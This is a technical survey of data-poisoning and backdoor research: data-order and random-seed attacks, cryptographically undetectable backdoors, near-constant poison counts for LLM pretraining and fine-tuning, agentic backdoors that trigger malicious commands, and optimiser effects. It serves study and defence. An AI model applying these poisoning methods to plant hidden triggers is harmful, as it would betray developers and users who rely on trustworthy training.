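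The theory behind the imitation does not fully cover these networks. Shumailov and colleagues argue that genuine batches can approximate any poisoned gradient if genuine gradients vary in every direction. But the gradients of 50,000 images can span at most 50,000 directions, while VGG16 has more than ten million parameters. Genuine batches therefore cannot match some poisoned gradients exactly, so the attack relies on rough approximations being good enough. In one test, the match improved much more slowly after the first hundred random batches.

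Rough approximations were also enough to change the label of a single chosen image. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 needed three to five malicious batches, MobileNet ten and VGG16 about fifty. On a small text classifier, a trigger of 50 commas worked 69% of the time at a batch size of 32, but only 5% at 128. This is probably because large random batches all have similar average gradients, so 300 draws rarely include an unusual one.

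### The source of the order

Training software shuffles data with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that produces a long sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so an attacker who learns the seed can predict the order of the data. If the attacker can set the seed, they can also choose among possible orders.

Setting a seed can look harmless. *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023) gives the example of a proposed code change, described as "make training more reproducible", that adds one line to fix the seed. However, a fixed seed gives far less control than the attacks of Shumailov and colleagues, which sort the data by loss as training proceeds. Twenty examples have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so a search through billions of seeds would almost certainly not find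 one that sorts a whole data set. The attacker can only simulate training with many seeds and keep the most harmful one. If the harm follows a bell curve, the worst of a million seeds will be nearly five standard deviations from the average, but this is little use to the attacker when ordinary runs hardly differ.

Random numbers determine the data order, the starting weights, the changes made to images during training, and which neurons are temporarily switched off by dropout. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) mentions only two known attacks that depend on exploiting randomness, one through the data order and the other through the changes to images.

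*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) also describes attacks on the starting weights and on dropout. It distinguishes two threat models. In one, the attacker exploits an existing weakness, such as a predictable seed. In the other, the attacker tampers with software that the developer relies on, which may be the source of the seed, a supporting library or the machine-learning framework. Tampering with the framework gives the attacker the most control but is the easiest to notice.

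Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 frameworks and libraries and found no common policy on seeds.

| Software | Where the default seed comes from |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | The operating system's random source, or the clock on 32-bit Windows |
| TensorFlow, NumPy | The operating system's random source |
| JAX | The user has to supply it |
| Keras | A fixed piece of text, "global_seed" |
| TF.Keras, the version of Keras for TensorFlow | A random number between 1 and 1 billion |
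| TensorFlow Federated | The clock |

A seed taken from the clock is easy to guess. TensorFlow Federated, a library for federated learning, can add random noise to hide what each participant contributed. A participant who can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window has only about ten million seeds to try, one for each microsecond. With the right seed, the participant can reproduce the noise and subtract it. This attack exposes private data rather than poisoning the model, but a shuffle seed taken from the clock is just as easy to find.

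Only two of the 13 frameworks, both privacy libraries, offered a cryptographically secure generator, whose output an attacker cannot predict from earlier output. One of them, Opacus, relies on an add-on that nobody has updated since 2021 and that needs extra effort to work with current versions. Most of the frameworks check that the same seed gives the same numbers but do not test whether those numbers follow the intended distribution.

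### Replacing and testing the generator

Prabhu and colleagues propose a tool, RNGGuard, that first scans a framework's source code for every function that uses random numbers. While a program runs, RNGGuard's static mode replaces unsafe calls, for example by supplying a generator seeded by the operating system where the program has not specified one. Its dynamic mode also runs statistical tests on samples of 100 random numbers and warns if a sample would be unlikely under the intended distribution.

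In the researchers' measurements on a small image network, one epoch took 15 seconds without protection, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. In a separate experiment with privacy noise, an epoch took 55 seconds without protection and 571 seconds with full testing. Testing only every tenth sequence, in parallel with training, cut the 571 seconds to 108.

The researchers tested RNGGuard with an attack that made a function for setting starting weights draw them from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve. RNGGuard detected and repaired the change. The researchers did not report a trial against data-order attacks, and statistical tests would probably miss a maliciously chosen seed, because its numbers come from a sound generator. The warning threshold is a probability of 1%, so about one in a hundred tests of a sound generator will raise a false alarm. RNGGuard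 also cannot stop a compromised storage system from rearranging the data after the shuffle.

### A backdoor planted through randomness alone

Tampering with random numbers can do more than change the order of the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that it can plant a backdoor even if the attacker trains the model exactly as instructed, on exactly the right data. The proof covers random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

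w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

The vectors g and the numbers b are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights w.

Adding a vector k to the input shifts the angle in each cosine by g·k full turns. A shift of half a turn, plus any whole number of turns, reverses the cosine's sign. The attacker therefore picks a secret k and draws every g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus ½. For example, if k = (1, 1), the vectors (0.2, 0.3), (1.1, 0.4) and (−0.9, 0.4) give 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Adding k to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine and of the total, so the model gives the opposite answer. This works whatever output weights the model has learned, so honest training does not remove the backdoor.

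The pattern in these vectors is easy to spot with two inputs, but with many inputs, finding the secret direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Under that assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. This also rules out detection by statistical tests such as RNGGuard's. Replacing the random number generator would still work, as long as the attacker does not control the replacement.

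For an input of d numbers, the attacker needs to alter only about dᵉ of them, where e can be any positive constant. With d = 10,000 and e = ¼, that is about ten numbers, though the proof is for very large d and does not guarantee this exact figure.

The backdoor has two limits. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, and then use the backdoor on any other input. The proof also requires the random vectors to stay fixed, whereas ordinary neural networks start with random weights and then train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a similar backdoor for random ReLU networks, but left open whether either backdoor can survive further gradient descent.

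A customer who outsources training could demand a mathematical proof that the provider ran the right algorithm on the right data. The proof would rule out this backdoor only if it also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, that the provider prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

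### How realistic the access is

Different organisations may run different parts of a large training system, so an attacker who can reorder the training data may not be able to change it. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk, the sampling software, the distributed storage manager and the software that loads data in advance as places to hide the attack. A developer who verifies the contents of every file would detect an altered image, but would not notice that the files had been reordered.

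The attacker still needs a lot of control. The attack by Shumailov and colleagues requires malicious code that can record the whole data set, train a substitute model and control what the real model receives, often for many epochs. Because the attack uses the first epoch to collect data, this version would have no later epoch to disrupt in most large language model training, which usually goes through most of the data only once. An attacker with an advance copy of the data could start earlier. The attack by Li and colleagues needs access to both the model and the data, which they consider realistic for an insider or a compromised training service. The backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues suits a dishonest training provider whose customer inspects everything except the random numbers.

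*Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026) cites two past backdoors in widely used software, one in the compression tool xz Utils and the other in Dual EC, a random number generator for encryption. Both cases show that attackers can tamper with such software, but neither involved training a model.

Availability attacks through data order are easy to notice when they reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, although the developer may not find the cause. A backdoor planted by replacement leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, but it makes some examples appear more often than they should. A developer could detect both attacks by recording the seed, recomputing the intended order and comparing it with the examples that reached the model. This check would not detect a malicious seed, so the developer also has to know where the seed came from.

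## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

A backdoor attacker usually controls a tiny part of the training data, so it matters whether more clean data weakens the attack. It does in the one-number model used earlier, where one poisoned value of 100 shifts θ by 1 when there are 99 zeros and by 0.1 when there are 999. The extra loss on the genuine examples, ½θ², falls from 0.5 to 0.005.

General damage to a language model does shrink in this way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law: it was proportional to the corrupted share raised to some power. That power is 2 in the one-number model, but in the language models it was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

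This dilution need not affect a backdoor, because clean data never contain the trigger. Suppose a model gives each text the score wx + ut, where x describes the ordinary content and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The slope for u is the error multiplied by t, so it is zero for every clean example, and only poisoned examples change u. If the ordinary content contributes a score of 0, the attacker wants a score of 1, and SGD uses one example at a time at a learning rate of 0.01, each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap. After 100 of them u is 0.63, after 250 it is 0.92 and after 500 it is 0.99, however many clean examples come in between.

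Real training is less favourable to the attacker. Weight decay shrinks u at every update, including the clean ones. If each update shrinks u by 0.001% and a poisoned example arrives every 1,000 updates, u settles at about 0.5. If one arrives every 10,000 updates, u settles at about 0.1, so dilution matters again. A network also has no parameter reserved for the trigger, so clean examples can change the parameters that the trigger shares with other text. Only experiments can show how strong these effects are.

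### 250 documents at four model sizes

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that means an implausible number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest on half and double that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

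Each poisoned document was the opening of a genuine document followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack aimed to make the finished model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity. Text has a perplexity of 50 if each token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely options. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

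| Parameters | Training tokens, approximately | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |

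In the successful runs, perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both.

Testing only three document counts gives only a rough estimate of the threshold. It could have doubled from 120 to 240 between the smallest model and the largest without changing any entry in the table. Measurements during training are more precise. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared in models of every size after they had seen a similar number of those documents.

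The amount of training data also grew with model size in the main runs. Larger models might have learned more from each document, which would hide some of the effect of diluting the poisoned examples with clean data. The extra runs on half and double the data address this, but only for the two smallest model sizes and over a fourfold range of data. Nobody has tested the result at the scale of current models such as DeepSeek-V4, which was trained on over 120 times as many tokens as the largest model in these runs.

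### Successive updates on poison

A second set of experiments tested a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved about halfway through its training. Each batch held 1,024 sequences. They varied how often a batch contained poison (every batch, every second or every fifth) and the share of poisoned sequences in those batches (10%, 25% or 50%).

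How often poisoned batches appeared made little difference, and at a given density (the share of examples in a poisoned batch that were poisoned), the attack succeeded after the same number of poisoned examples. At higher densities, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to take a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A thousand poisoned examples fill about ten batches at a density of 10% but only two at 50%.

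A two-layer model shows why this could happen. Suppose its output is the product ab, both weights start at 0.1, and the attacker wants an output of 1. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so each update makes the next one larger. A single update at a learning rate of 1 raises the output from 0.01 to 0.040. Ten updates at a rate of 0.1, as if each batch held a tenth of the poison, raise it to 0.064.

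The hypothesis is untested, and the number of updates cannot be the whole explanation, because at higher densities the models needed more poisoned examples but slightly fewer updates. The question matters little for a realistic attack on pretraining, where a few hundred poisoned documents scattered over a huge corpus would seldom share a batch.

Clean training before the attack gave no protection either. Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples, at the same low learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches.

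### Poison in fine-tuning data

In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a similar test of the language-switching backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

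The number needed may still grow very slowly with the size of the dataset. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama results implies that 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one describes the range they tested but is a poor basis for extrapolation.

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The one-parameter trigger model also predicts an increase, because each poisoned example moves u less at a lower rate. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" only for a given training procedure. Muhamed and colleagues found that it also depends on which examples the attacker poisons.

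### Fading under clean training

A backdoor tends to fade when training continues without poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until the language switch worked almost every time, then trained it for at least 1,700 more updates on clean data. Attack success fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 updates. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

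Another run used five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and clean data for the rest. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so each further drop of the same size took much longer than the last. Just after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor, but clean training soon stopped this. A short period of clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find by accident while leaving most of it in place.

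Because of this fading, the position of the poison in the training data matters. In the Llama experiments, the attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through fine-tuning. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective, and 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced its success to nearly zero. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it does under many schedules, late poison was also ineffective.

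One result does not fit this account. Twenty poisoned examples at the start left a backdoor that still partly worked after the clean data, but twenty at the end failed to install one. When less clean fine-tuning came first, fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean fine-tuning moved the weights to where the backdoor was harder to learn, but they have no good explanation. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Pythia result, where earlier clean training made no difference.

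### Survival through safety training

The main gap in the 2025 study is that it did not put the pretrained models through the kind of safety training developers carry out before release. Souly and colleagues only simulated it, by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero on Pythia. A real developer would not know which behaviour to train against, so ordinary safety training might remove less of the backdoor. The study also did not test complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an AI agent.

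In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Most of the successful poison was ordinary-looking documents that stated a false rule, linking a trigger to a command that would run the attacker's program. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typed commands, through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on only clean data.

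The table shows how often the finished agents produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string inserted into the text | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. Since all three models trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned data, this increase comes from model size alone. This result supports the idea that larger models compensate for dilution by learning more from each poisoned document.

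The attack needed far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. Hu and colleagues did not vary the corpus size, so their experiments do not test whether the required number stays constant as clean data grow. The experiments do show that the number of poisoned documents that makes a model write gibberish may be far too small to create a lasting backdoor that makes an agent take an action.

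### Other thresholds, and clean data that help the attacker

Fine-tuning experiments in 2026 confirmed that the count matters more than the share, but the thresholds differed widely. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor for tool-using agents. The number of poisoned examples decided whether the attack worked, and it never worked with fewer than 750. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports over 90% success with 23 poisoned examples when training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. The number needed evidently depends on the behaviour and the training method, so 250 is not a general safety limit, and an attack may need more or fewer examples.

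Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, generated without the German instruction and for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

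Longer training did not cause the effect. The same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced a success rate of at most 4%. In a set of 30,000 lists, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this by the contrast between poisoned and clean data. If every training example contains both the task and the trigger, the data don't show which of them calls for German. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is 3w + u, where 3w comes from the number task and u from the trigger, and training has to make the total 1. Regularisation favours small weights, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is w = 0.3 and u = 0.1. The trigger then contributes only 0.1 in a conversation without the number task. Adding clean examples of the number task without the trigger,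 for which the total should be 0, forces w to 0 and u to 1.

Clean data have this effect only if they resemble the poisoned examples. Unrelated instructions did not produce it on their own, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. The effect also appeared in other settings. In a small digit classifier, adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the trigger raised attack success from 9.8% to 60.5%. A developer who tests a suspicious data set by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that works once the data set is combined with the rest of the training data.

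### Poison share and trigger strength

An attacker with few poisoned examples can compensate with a more conspicuous trigger. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that image classifiers learned a backdoor faster when the attacker poisoned a larger share of the data or used a larger trigger, and when the model was more flexible. Some strongly regularised models resisted the backdoor and still classified ordinary images accurately.

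Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out the exact trade-off for a very small model. Its inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves those inputs a distance A in the direction of the trigger and gives them the other class's label. The distance is measured in units of the cloud's own spread. The model is a single neuron:

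f(x) = w·x + ½β(u·x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's position along a direction u, called the feature, and β sets that term's weight.

With fixed features, β is zero and only the linear term can respond to the trigger. Poisoned inputs have a value of about A in the trigger direction and make up a share π of their class, so their gradients give that direction a weight proportional to πA. At test time, the trigger changes an input's score by this weight times A, which is proportional to πA². If the attacker cuts π a hundredfold, A has to grow tenfold to keep the change the same.

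With learned features, u points along the trigger and the neuron squares the displacement. Training now makes β proportional to πA², and an input with the trigger multiplies β by A², so the trigger's effect is proportional to πA⁴. If π falls a hundredfold, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong to have the same effect.

| Cut in the poisoned share | Increase in trigger strength, fixed features | Increase in trigger strength, learned features |
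|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 32 times |

When the poisoned share is small, the squared term contributes A²/2 times as much to the attack as the linear term, or 12.5 times as much for a trigger five times the spread of the data. The loss of ordinary accuracy is proportional to π² in both cases, so with a small share it is negligible and the developer is unlikely to notice it.

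The exact results are for an idealised case in which the model has one neuron, the clouds are exactly Gaussian, and training finds the perfect fit to unlimited data under a squared loss. Seddik and Seddik also set the feature to the direction most sensitive to the trigger instead of training it. When they trained the feature as well, it reached between 64% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger.

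Their tests agreed with the two laws, but they used poisoned shares between 1% and 36%, thousands of times larger than those in the pretraining experiments. In one comparison, on handwritten 3s and 8s with 1% poison, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. The models were not otherwise equal, since their ordinary accuracy was 97% and 85%.

Seddik and Seddik offer the theory as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it does not predict that number. Under the theory, if the trigger is unchanged, the poisoned share must stay constant, so the number of poisoned documents must grow with the corpus. Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same, yet the poisoned share fell about 22-fold between their smallest and largest main models. By the learned-feature law, the trigger would have had to become about 2.2 times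 stronger to compensate.

The discrepancy may come from the clean data. In the theory, clean inputs vary in the trigger's direction, so training on them counteracts any weight placed on it. But a rare string hardly ever occurs in clean text. If the clean inputs' spread in the trigger's direction is therefore close to zero, even a faint trigger has a very large A. By the formulas, a trigger needs the fewest poisoned examples where the clean data vary least, although the paper's commentary states the opposite.

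### When a stronger trigger helps the defender

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, also found that triggers work best in directions where the data vary least. Their main result concerns an attacker who can make the trigger as strong as they like in the training data but not at test time, when, for example, a sticker on a road sign has to stay small. As the training trigger grew stronger, attack success rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on clean inputs increased. They proved this for linear models under certain conditions and observed the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

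A single weight u for the trigger is enough to reproduce the peak. Let φ be the poisoned share, α the strength of the training trigger and λ the strength of regularisation. If poisoned examples should get a score of 1 and the trigger supplies αu, the best weight under a squared loss is

u = φα/(λ + φα²)

With λ = φ, u is 0.19 at α = 0.2, 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.19 at α = 5. Fitting a weak trigger reduces the loss too little to outweigh the regularisation penalty. A strong trigger reaches the desired score with a small weight, so a fainter trigger at test time has little effect. Strong triggers also make the poisoned examples easy to fit without distorting the weights for ordinary content, which is why clean accuracy improves.

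In this example the peak lies at α = √(λ/φ), so an attacker with a hundredth as much poison does best with a training trigger ten times as strong. Seddik and Seddik found the same exponent for fixed features. The two papers disagree about very strong triggers only because Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time, whereas Flynn and colleagues keep the test trigger fixed.

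## Whether the choice of optimiser changes the risk

At β₂ = 0.999, Adam can amplify a rare gradient up to about 32 times relative to SGD, so it could make a rare trigger easier to plant. Experiments do not show this effect consistently. SGD resisted some attacks much better than Adam, but in other tests the two differed by only a few percentage points, in either direction. The learning rate and other training settings often made a larger difference than the choice of optimiser.

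### SGD compared with Adam

Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded in 2021 that models trained with SGD were "significantly harder to poison" than models trained with Adam. They tested two clean-label attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, which try to change the label the model gives a single target image. Feature collision alters each poisoned image until the network's internal features for it nearly match the target's. Convex polytope alters a group of images until a weighted average of their features matches the target's.

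By contrast, Wang and Zhao (2025) found in *BackWeak* that the optimiser had only a minor influence on their backdoor attack. The attack targets knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model. The attacker publishes a teacher containing a backdoor. Because the developer's data are clean, the student can learn the backdoor only from the teacher's outputs.

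The table shows attack success rates from both papers. The backdoor rates are for students that learned from the teacher's output probabilities.

| Study | Attack and data | Training stage where the optimiser differed | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | Developer's pre-training | 51% | 42% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Convex polytope, CIFAR-10 | Developer's pre-training | 12% | 37% |
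| Wang and Zhao | Distillation backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Attacker's fine-tuning of the teacher | 97.4% | 94.3% |
| Wang and Zhao | Distillation backdoor, ImageNet-50 | Attacker's fine-tuning of the teacher | 72.6% | 76.3% |
| Wang and Zhao | Distillation backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Developer's training of the student | 97.4% | 96.8% |

The figures from 2021 only partly support the paper's conclusion. Convex polytope did 25 points worse against SGD than against Adam, but feature collision did nine points better. With 100 trials per figure, the feature collision gap could easily be chance, while the convex polytope gap almost certainly is not. The main text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope with SGD, which is still well below the 37% for Adam.

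All four figures come from models trained with data augmentation (random flips and crops of the images). In the original set-ups, which used Adam without augmentation, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%. Augmentation therefore probably protected the models more than the switch to SGD did.

The experiment also did not test how SGD and Adam respond to poisoned gradients during pre-training, because the poison was added only during fine-tuning. The networks differed in the features they had already learned from clean images. Both attacks manipulate those features, so a network with different features may be harder to attack even if poison affects its later updates in the same way.

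Wang and Zhao started with a clean teacher and fine-tuned it on data in which 30% of the images carried a faint trigger. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for SGD and 0.000001 for Adam, because they expected SGD's rate to make Adam's updates too large. SGD gave the higher success rate on CIFAR-10 with all three distillation methods they tried, and Adam gave the higher rate on ImageNet-50. No gap exceeded four points, but several success rates were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference.

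In the same experiments, the learning rate decided whether the attack worked at all. The backdoor worked almost every time on the teacher at every rate tested, but it passed to the student only at low rates:

| SGD learning rate for the teacher | Success on the teacher | Success on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 3.6% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 33.5% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 97.4% |

Wang and Zhao suggest that at a high rate the teacher learns the trigger as an isolated exception, so its outputs on clean images don't change. At a low rate, the backdoor also shifts those outputs slightly, and the student copies the shift.

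### One noise pattern, nine ways of training

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested an availability attack in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*. They slightly altered every training image so that a model trained on them would fail on unaltered images. Someone might do this to stop others from training on scraped photographs. The added patterns differ between classes and are easy to learn, so the network relies on them instead of the objects in the pictures.

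The table shows the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, averaged over three optimisers (plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam), each under three learning-rate schedules. Lower accuracy means a more effective poison. The same network reached about 94% on clean data.

| Poison | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive: each pixel's change follows from those of its neighbours | 12.2% | 1.2 |
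| Error-maximising: computed to raise a trained network's loss | 16.6% | 2.8 |
| Regions-16: a grid of 16 coloured patches for each class | 18.7% | 5.5 |
| Regions-4: a grid of four coloured patches for each class | 22.9% | 7.6 |
| Error-minimising: computed to lower a network's loss | 23.0% | 7.2 |
| Random noise: one fixed noise pattern for each class | 33.4% | 31.2 |

The autoregressive poison worked with every combination, while the random noise must have failed with at least one. For example, seven runs at 17% and two at 91% would give roughly the average and spread in the last row. The paper does not break the results down by optimiser, so the failures could come from the optimiser, the schedule or a particular pairing of the two.

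The random noise was also less effective on other networks and at lower strength. It cut accuracy to 18% on ResNet-18, but only to 82% on VGG-19 and 87% on EfficientNet, two other image networks. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues halved the strength of the noise, ResNet-18's accuracy rose to about 94%, while the autoregressive poison at half strength still kept it at 14%. A poison that only just works can fail after almost any change in training, including a change of optimiser.

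### Why the comparisons disagree

A fair comparison is difficult because the same learning rate η produces different step sizes under different optimisers. Under SGD with a momentum coefficient of 0.9, a parameter with a steady gradient g moves by about 10ηg per step. Under Adam it moves by about η, whatever the size of g. At the rates Wang and Zhao chose, the two steps are equal when g is 0.001. A parameter with a gradient of 0.01 moves ten times as far under SGD as under Adam, and one with 0.0001 moves a tenth as far. No single pair of rates can make the steps equal for the whole network.

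Researchers can instead tune each optimiser separately, but the result then depends on who does the tuning. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning, as in the distillation attack, picks the learning rate at which the backdoor works best, while a developer picks the one that gives the best accuracy on clean data. Wang and Zhao found small gaps between optimisers on the attacker's side, which shows that an attacker can succeed with either, but not how well a fixed set of poisoned data would work if a developer switched optimisers.

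Adam's limited step size helps against availability attacks that make training diverge. This may be why the images that Bouaziz and colleagues built from harmful gradients could make SGD diverge but only slowed Adam on the same network. Limiting the step size does less to stop a backdoor, which can be planted through small, consistent steps in one direction.

Researchers usually develop an attack against one optimiser and then test it on another. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used only models pre-trained with Adam. A lower success rate against SGD could mean that SGD is safer, or that nobody had adapted the attack to it. Something similar happened with data augmentation, which cut the success of *Witches' Brew* to about a third until the attacker simulated the same augmentation while making the poison.

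The choice of poisoned examples can also distort a comparison. Muhamed and colleagues saw attack success range from 3% to 80% when they changed only which examples were poisoned. If a study tests each optimiser on one poisoned set, its results may reflect how well that set suits each optimiser. A convincing comparison would need many poisoned sets, separate tuning for each optimiser and an attacker who adapts to both.

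These comparisons do not include Muon, and the newer evidence on AdamW concerns a different threat. *TamperBench* (2026) measures how easily someone who has a language model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. With AdamW and 64 examples, the strongest attacks that trained an adapter scored about 0.63 on a measure of harmfulness. Adding SGD and Adafactor as options did not produce a stronger attack, and the best settings still used AdamW. Using 3,000 examples raised the score to about 0.70. The attacker runs the whole training process here, so the result does not show which optimiser best resists a few poisoned examples in a developer's own training.

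Muon may be more vulnerable, because in the shuffled-text experiment of Liu, Wang and Zhang it memorised more random text than AdamW, and AdamW memorised more than SGD. A model that quickly learns rare or meaningless sequences might also quickly learn a rare trigger. But learning a backdoor means learning one rule that works on many inputs, which is different from memorising particular sequences, so the optimisers may not rank in the same order for backdoors.

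### Honest participants' settings in federated learning

In federated learning, the developer can change the training settings of honest participants without changing those of the attackers. Lachnit and Karame (2025) showed in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* that this can make backdoors much weaker. Their participants trained with SGD and momentum, so the results apply to SGD's settings and don't show whether switching to another optimiser would reduce the risk.

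In each round, each selected participant trains the current model on local data for several updates, and the server averages the resulting parameter changes. A higher learning rate makes a participant's change larger, so that change has more influence on the average.

Suppose one in ten participants is malicious, and an honest gradient for some parameter is 1 while the attacker's is −1. If everyone takes one step, the parameter changes by

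−0.9 × (honest rate) + 0.1 × (attacker's rate)

With an honest rate of 0.05 and an attacker's rate of 0.5, the parameter moves 0.005 in the attacker's direction. If the honest rate is raised to 0.1, the parameter instead moves 0.04 in the opposite direction, and the attacker needs a rate above 0.9 to reverse that.

An attacker can respond by raising their own learning rate, since the server announces honest participants' settings to everyone. Lachnit and Karame found that this helps only up to a point. When honest participants used a rate of 0.1, one attack gained about 11 percentage points by doubling its rate to 0.2. In some attacks, though, very high rates made the whole model diverge, which also destroyed the backdoor.

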